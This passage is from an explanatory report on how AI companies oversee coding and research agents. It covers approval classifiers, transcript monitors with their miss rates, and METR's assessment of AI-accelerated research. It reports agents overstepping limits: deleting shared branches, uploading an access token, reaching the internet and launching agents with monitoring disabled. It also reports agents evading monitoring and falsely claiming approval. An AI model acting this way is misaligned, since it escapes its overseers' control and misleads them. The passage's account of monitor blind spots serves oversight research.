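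Decisions about accounts leave more time for review than decisions about single requests. OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks that span many requests and partly to find false positives. It logs every time a person looks at the data. Both companies let users appeal bans, and each company decides the appeals against its own bans. The share of appeals that succeed would be a useful but incomplete measure of wrongful bans, because many people open an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

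Government institutes provide the main outside check on the safeguards. The UK institute tested prototypes of the first Constitutional Classifiers. It also worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research organisation FAR.AI to test versions of the classifiers' successor. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June retraining and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. OpenAI also works with both institutes. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release.

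## Operating logs: automated approval and monitoring of AI agents

An AI agent can run commands, delete files and send data to other computers, so a person or an automated system has to decide which of these actions to allow. Coding agents used to ask a person by default. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system), according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now send these requests to a model instead, and other models check the logs of what agents have done. Much of the evidence for both changes consists of counts from those logs.

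### How auto mode approves an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, partly because of agent mistakes it had recorded internally. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agents were trying to finish the task but went further than the user wanted.

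Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of permission:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that match narrow rules the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It starts with a quick check, answering yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier considers it again and reasons through the case.

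The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions. But without the results, the classifier can't determine, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel job "abc123" looked up that ID or invented it. When Anthropic gave the classifier the full record, it caught fewer overeager actions, and when it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

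Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error | Quick check alone | With the reasoned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the quick check would stop 850, and the reasoned check would release all but 40. But the reasoned check also releases some dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 overeager actions, and the sample is so small that the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed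 code change) has not agreed to a forced upload that overwrites the shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach, so after a false alarm it normally only has to try again. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or stops if no user is present.

### OpenAI's auto-review

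Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't reach the network. It used to ask the user before doing anything outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI gave this decision to a second agent, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, in April 2026. They illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

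| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer denied it and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer denied it and Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. Automated approval therefore reduced interruptions by a factor of 240, close to OpenAI's general estimate of 200.

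The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, it sees the user's messages, the updates that Codex shows the user, relevant actions and their results, and the action awaiting approval. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent itself might have written to mislead it.

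In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletion and tampering, the figure for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, although they considered most of the extra misses too minor to block. Anthropic's figures imply a rate of 83% for overeager actions, but the two rates don't show which system is safer because Anthropic's test used real incidents and OpenAI's used invented ones.

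OpenAI warns customers not to treat auto-review as a guarantee of security. Its testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. A model hiding its intentions could do harm there, or disguise a harmful request as harmless.

### How carefully people approved

Both companies argue that permission prompts had stopped giving users much protection. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of them, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. Users object more often when a decision requires thought, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

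Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode judged the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
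|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the explanation that people stop reading the prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because none of the code was theirs, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The experiment used obviously dangerous commands, whereas the classifier's known weakness is cases where it is unclear whether the user agreed. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to believe that manual approval, as people ordinarily do it, is safer than auto mode.

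Many users had also stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let practically any command through, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets any Python program run. These people had no check in place, so even a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions would give them some protection. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who reads every command carefully might lose protection by switching to the classifier.

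Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

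Automated approval is also meant to save time. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans, and Anthropic uses it by default for all its own work with Claude Code. In one internal case, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 containers (isolated software environments) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

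Users can change the rules or switch to another mode, and administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. Anthropic has added a category of "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

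### Reading the logs afterwards

An approval classifier has to decide within moments and mostly evaluates one action at a time. A monitor that runs afterwards can read the whole transcript of an agent's session and detect a pattern that no single action reveals, but by then the agent has already acted.

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a monitoring model reads the full history of a session within about 30 minutes of its end, and people examine some of the cases it flags. OpenAI's figures imply that the system escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 sessions for review.

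Anthropic published more detailed figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time. One system checks agents' actions before they run. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed from that month, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. After further automated filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of them.

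Anthropic did not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues inferred it. The monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply a total of

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50 \text{ million} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100 \text{ million}$$

transcripts a week. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million.

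| Step | Number | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| Block an action before it runs | More than 21,000 in August | 1 in 47,000 actions |
| Flag a transcript afterwards | About 100,000 a week | 1 or 2 in 1,000 transcripts |
| Have a person read it | About 50 a week | 1 in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or 1 in 1 to 2 million of all transcripts |

A transcript can contain hundreds of actions, and the later monitor may flag it for a single worrying moment, so the table does not show that this monitor is much stricter than the blocking system. More false alarms are also acceptable from the monitor, because flagging a transcript interrupts nobody.

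The counts may not cover the same activity. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, there would have been roughly 220 to 440 million in August, so a billion decisions would average only two to five per transcript. That seems low for agents that can work for hours. Many transcripts may come from short jobs that one agent gives another, or the two systems may watch different sets of agents. Similarly, at auto mode's earlier false positive rate of 0.4%, a billion harmless actions would have led to four million blocks, not about 21,000. Anthropic may have improved the classifier since March, or the billion may include many routine actions that the March sample left out.

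There are too many transcripts for people to read them all. At five minutes each, reading the 100,000 flagged every week would take more than 200 full-time staff, and reading all 50 million would take about 100,000. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their own Claude agents produced. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

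People also check agents' work outside the 50 transcripts, such as when an engineer reads code an agent wrote or notices an odd result, but safety logs don't include these checks. The figure covers dedicated safety review, where the monitor's ranking determines what people read. If the monitor ranks the most serious cases at the top, reviewing 50 a week may be enough to find them, but people will probably never read a serious case that it ranks 5,000th.

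### Automated code review

Unlike monitoring, which looks for harmful behaviour, code review looks for mistakes in the code. OpenAI automated it because agents produce more code than people can thoroughly check, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that had got past engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot service.

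This measures recall on one group of known failures. Anthropic didn't publish how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and a reviewer that flags everything would catch every bug. The test also used incidents on a service with many users, where faults tend to become obvious. An error in training code can go unnoticed for much longer, as the rounding fault at Argonne did. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic merges, so the reviewer, like a model grader, may share the author's blind spots.

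### From flag to intervention

Even a correct flag prevents further harm only if somebody acts on it in time. Pistillo and colleagues quote the timing of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent had used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a chatbot outside the company:

- OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes.
- A person began reviewing it three minutes later.
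- OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

The software and the first reviewer were both quick, and nearly all of the delay came after a person had started to look. Some of that time may have been necessary, since stopping a run too quickly can destroy useful work or evidence, but an agent can take many actions in 2.5 hours. Under OpenAI's procedure, staff are expected to dismiss a flag as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

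Reviews at Anthropic can take much longer. The company reports that people almost always read an escalated transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is new. This is fast enough to discover a bad tendency in a model and change its training or permissions, but too slow to interrupt a particular agent. To do that, Anthropic relies on the system that blocks actions, though an agent can try something else after a block.

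A serious incident could also produce more flags than people can handle. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to read. A company would surely assign more people in an emergency, but neither company has published evidence of how quickly it could do so.

### Incidents that nobody flagged

Logs record missed cases as normal activity, so they can't show how much harm got through. Counts of blocked chat requests have the same limitation. If the number of flags falls, agents may be behaving better, or the monitor may have become worse at detecting problems.

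Some missed incidents are discovered later. In 2026 Anthropic found that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had reached the real internet and affected outside parties. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, one incident from April went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August Anthropic found another incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had left out.

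Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again. It shows the value of keeping logs, since they had held evidence of the January incident for seven months. But a search for internet access reveals little about other kinds of misbehaviour, such as quietly doing poor work.

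The number of cases found depends heavily on the behaviour searched for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from the research organisation Transluce and a public dataset. It found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of misrepresenting success also in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These rates are at least ten times the share of transcripts that Anthropic's monitor flags, but the sessions, agents and definition of a severe case all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's monitor misses nine cases in ten.

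Incidents can also be missed because an agent isn't monitored at all. Anthropic and OpenAI both claim nearly complete coverage, but Anthropic's figures are for its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in most settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, says the company had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It had also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and added a classifier to that training, which it modified to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitoring. OpenAI has reported cases in which its agents launched other agents with monitoring disabled. Outside testers have also found gaps, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in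 quality.

Companies have measured human review least. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the steps in which models summarise flagged transcripts and people review them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Nobody outside the companies can tell how often reviewers dismiss real problems, so Pistillo and colleagues propose testing them with planted flaws. The experiment with permission prompts gives some reason for concern, although a specialist reading 50 transcripts a week has far more time for each decision than a programmer answering 50 prompts a day.

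Independent checks have so far had limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that such evaluators test six claims about monitoring, starting with whether it covers every place where agents work. Both writers are at Apollo Research, which has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

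These checks may become harder to carry out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work. The institute has also been tracking the properties of models that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, some faster than it had expected.

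## Experiments, ratings and an outside assessment: how far AI directs research

Many of the agents whose logs Anthropic monitors are doing research and deciding what to try next. These decisions come up less often than requests to run a command, but a bad one can waste weeks of computing time. Some are about how to reach a goal that a person has set, and others are about which goal to pursue. Software already makes many of the decisions about how to reach a goal. The evidence on how far it also chooses goals comes from small experiments, ratings of how much of the work AI does, and an outside assessment of one company.

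### AlphaEvolve's search for better code

AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better versions of a program. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator that can run any version and score it. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It draws some earlier versions and their scores from a database.
2. Gemini models read them and propose changes to the code.
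3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
4. Promising versions go into the database for later rounds to build on.

Google used it on Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve looked for a formula to rank the machines that could take a job, and tested its candidates in a simulator on records of past work. It found this one:

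$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula favours machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory:

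| | Free before the job | $c$ | $m$ | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| Machine B | 5 processors, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.6 | 1 processor, 48 GB |

The job goes to machine A, which can then take another job of the same kind. On machine B, the job would have left 48 gigabytes of memory and almost no processors to use it. By the time of the announcement, Google had used the formula for more than a year and estimated that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google preferred it to a rule learned by a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug a short formula. Google put a fixed rule into operation, although AlphaEvolve chose every step of the search that produced it.

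The agent also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a coming generation of Google's AI chips by removing unneeded bits, and the chip's designers checked the change. It mattered little in practice because software used later in the design process found the same simplification independently. The agent affected model development more directly by finding a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made the multiplication code 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

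Google measured the scheduling and training gains in systems it runs, so they are better evidence than most benchmark scores, although outsiders can't check them. All three problems had an evaluator that could score a candidate quickly and automatically, but nobody has one that can judge whether a research programme is worth running on a company's chips for a month.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

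Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

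The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Experts have already worked on production code, so much less waste remains. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

In METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a research engineering problem. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found the first improvements quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

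METR has since begun to measure what people achieve with AI. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. But the pilot covered one task with a clear measure of success, and it compared only the two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

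Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project. In a demonstration that the company published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor $F$ was the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling $C$ was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A method that reached performance $S$ recovered this share of the gap:

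$$\frac{S - F}{C - F}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the people would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working 40 hours each would have put in a tenth of that time, so the people recovered more of the gap per hour, though the last part of a gap is usually harder to recover than the first. The experiment shows that a company with a reliable score can buy a lot of competent research for $18,000. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric,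 and a method can do well on a rubric for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

### Choosing the next step

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the session up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

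Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The choice of moments favours the models. If two equally good chess players each make an occasional bad move, someone who collects only the first player's bad moves and asks the second for alternatives will conclude that the second is much better. A model with judgement equal to the researchers' should therefore have won well over half of the comparisons, so Opus 4.5's 51% suggests that its judgement was worse than theirs overall.

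Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share $p$ of all research decisions resembles the first set and the rest resemble the second, a model as good as Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall when

$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1 - p) = 0.50$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.68. Researchers would have to be on a detour at more than two thirds of their decisions for the model to be the better guide. That seems unlikely for skilled staff, although the 20% describes several models and the best one may have done better.

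Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, either. The judge knew the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to imagine the outcome of the model's suggestion, and so could miss flaws that only trying it would reveal. The test is useful for tracking whether newer models make better suggestions, but it gives little reason to let a model choose the next step without a person's approval.

### Anthropic's automation index

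Experiments cover a few tasks chosen for testing. Anthropic's automation index is meant to describe the company's research as a whole, using the scale from AL0 to AL5. IT之家 describes how Anthropic built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, of which 378 were at the finest level, or about one for every 40 tasks.
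3. Claude investigated how the company carries out the tasks in these categories and what part AI plays.
4. A separate Claude read the findings and assigned an automation level.

The published results for August 2026 imply this distribution:

| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| AL5, autonomous | None |
| AL4, AI leads | About 26% |
| AL3, AI collaborates | More than 64% |
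| AL0 to AL2 | Less than 10% |

In February, AI had led less than 1% of the work. None of the work was rated AL5, so by these ratings Anthropic had not fully handed over any of the research tasks it measured. But the ratings can't show how carefully people approved the work that AI led, and evidence from permission prompts suggests that they may often have approved it quickly.

Claude rated its own contribution, so the index may have the same self-preference and shared errors as other model graders. If the work records include agents' own summaries, any exaggeration in them could also carry over into the ratings. AL3 and AL4 differ in degree, and so much work is rated AL3 that a slightly more generous rater could add many percentage points to the 26%. The rise since February is more convincing than the 26% figure, provided the rater drew the line between AL3 and AL4 in the same place both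 times.

People who do the work could test the index by rating a sample themselves without seeing Claude's ratings, as agreement studies test other graders. Anthropic plans to bring outside evaluators into the company, who are also meant to monitor measures like this one.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) His forecast assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those AI has already taken over. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones may be harder, but the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months was faster than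 most people would have predicted.

### Lines of code and staff surveys

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times, according to the company's October securities filing. Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

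Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold increase in code means for research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the gain depends on how easily better code can make up for the rest of the work. If a line of code is worth as much as before, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If agents write longer programs to do the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the true gain is smaller.

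Staff estimates are higher. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company called the overall picture plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research urged Anthropic to define the productivity gain more precisely and say how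 large its leaders believed it to be. Redwood added that, ideally, an outside organisation would survey the staff.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models improve, which is what these measures are meant to represent. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time posts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model but, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

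The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by Epoch AI. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's index links many benchmarks through a formula from the same family as those used in educational testing:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

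$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were tested on both.

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that month, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company made nearly two years of its former progress in one year. The result depends on how the analysis is done:

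| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later growth look too fast, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Anthropic's earlier figure, in a system card, was about 1.7, and newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

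From all its evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, meaning those with answers that software can check. It wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction is important because METR is unsure how far progress on such tasks carries over to other work.

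METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase and everything else for 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. Most of its reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI are in the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

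METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

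A doubling of progress implies that AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capability grows because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before.

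Finding better methods takes researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$. If both matter equally, a simple economic model gives

$$\text{rate of improvement} \propto \sqrt{L \times E}$$

With $E$ unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because each discovery makes the next harder to find. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12 times.

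That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the calculation magnifies small differences in the first number. Under the same simple assumptions, before any allowance for harder discoveries and with AI credited for all the acceleration, METR's figures give a very wide range:

| Overall progress | Improvement in methods | Implied gain in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
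| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |

The lowest row of labour gains is close to what employees reported in March, and the highest is almost twice what they report now. Neither the benchmark data nor the surveys are precise enough to confirm the other.

The calculation also assumes that labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the view that computing power strictly limits research. Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become the limit later, when agents have more good ideas than the company has chips to test them. Some methods may also work, or be discoverable, only at larger scales.

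### The August risk report and the acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from extra compute or other inputs.

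METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also thought the report's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

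The August report kept the risk from automated research at "low". In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is sees less confidence in that rating than before, because Anthropic's best tests based on set tasks had saturated, meaning that the models had come close to the top score. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

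METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

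The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so a company has a lot of freedom to decide which side of a precise threshold to report. In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

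METR's assessment and the announcement therefore don't exactly confirm each other. METR estimated past progress on tasks with checkable answers and compared it with a period ending in October 2025. The policy concerns capabilities overall, uses a different baseline and lets the company count an expected speed-up.

### METR's independence and the redacted evidence

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted items included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR reports that both its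 own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

Readers therefore need to know how free METR was to reach an unwelcome conclusion. It made several disclosures:

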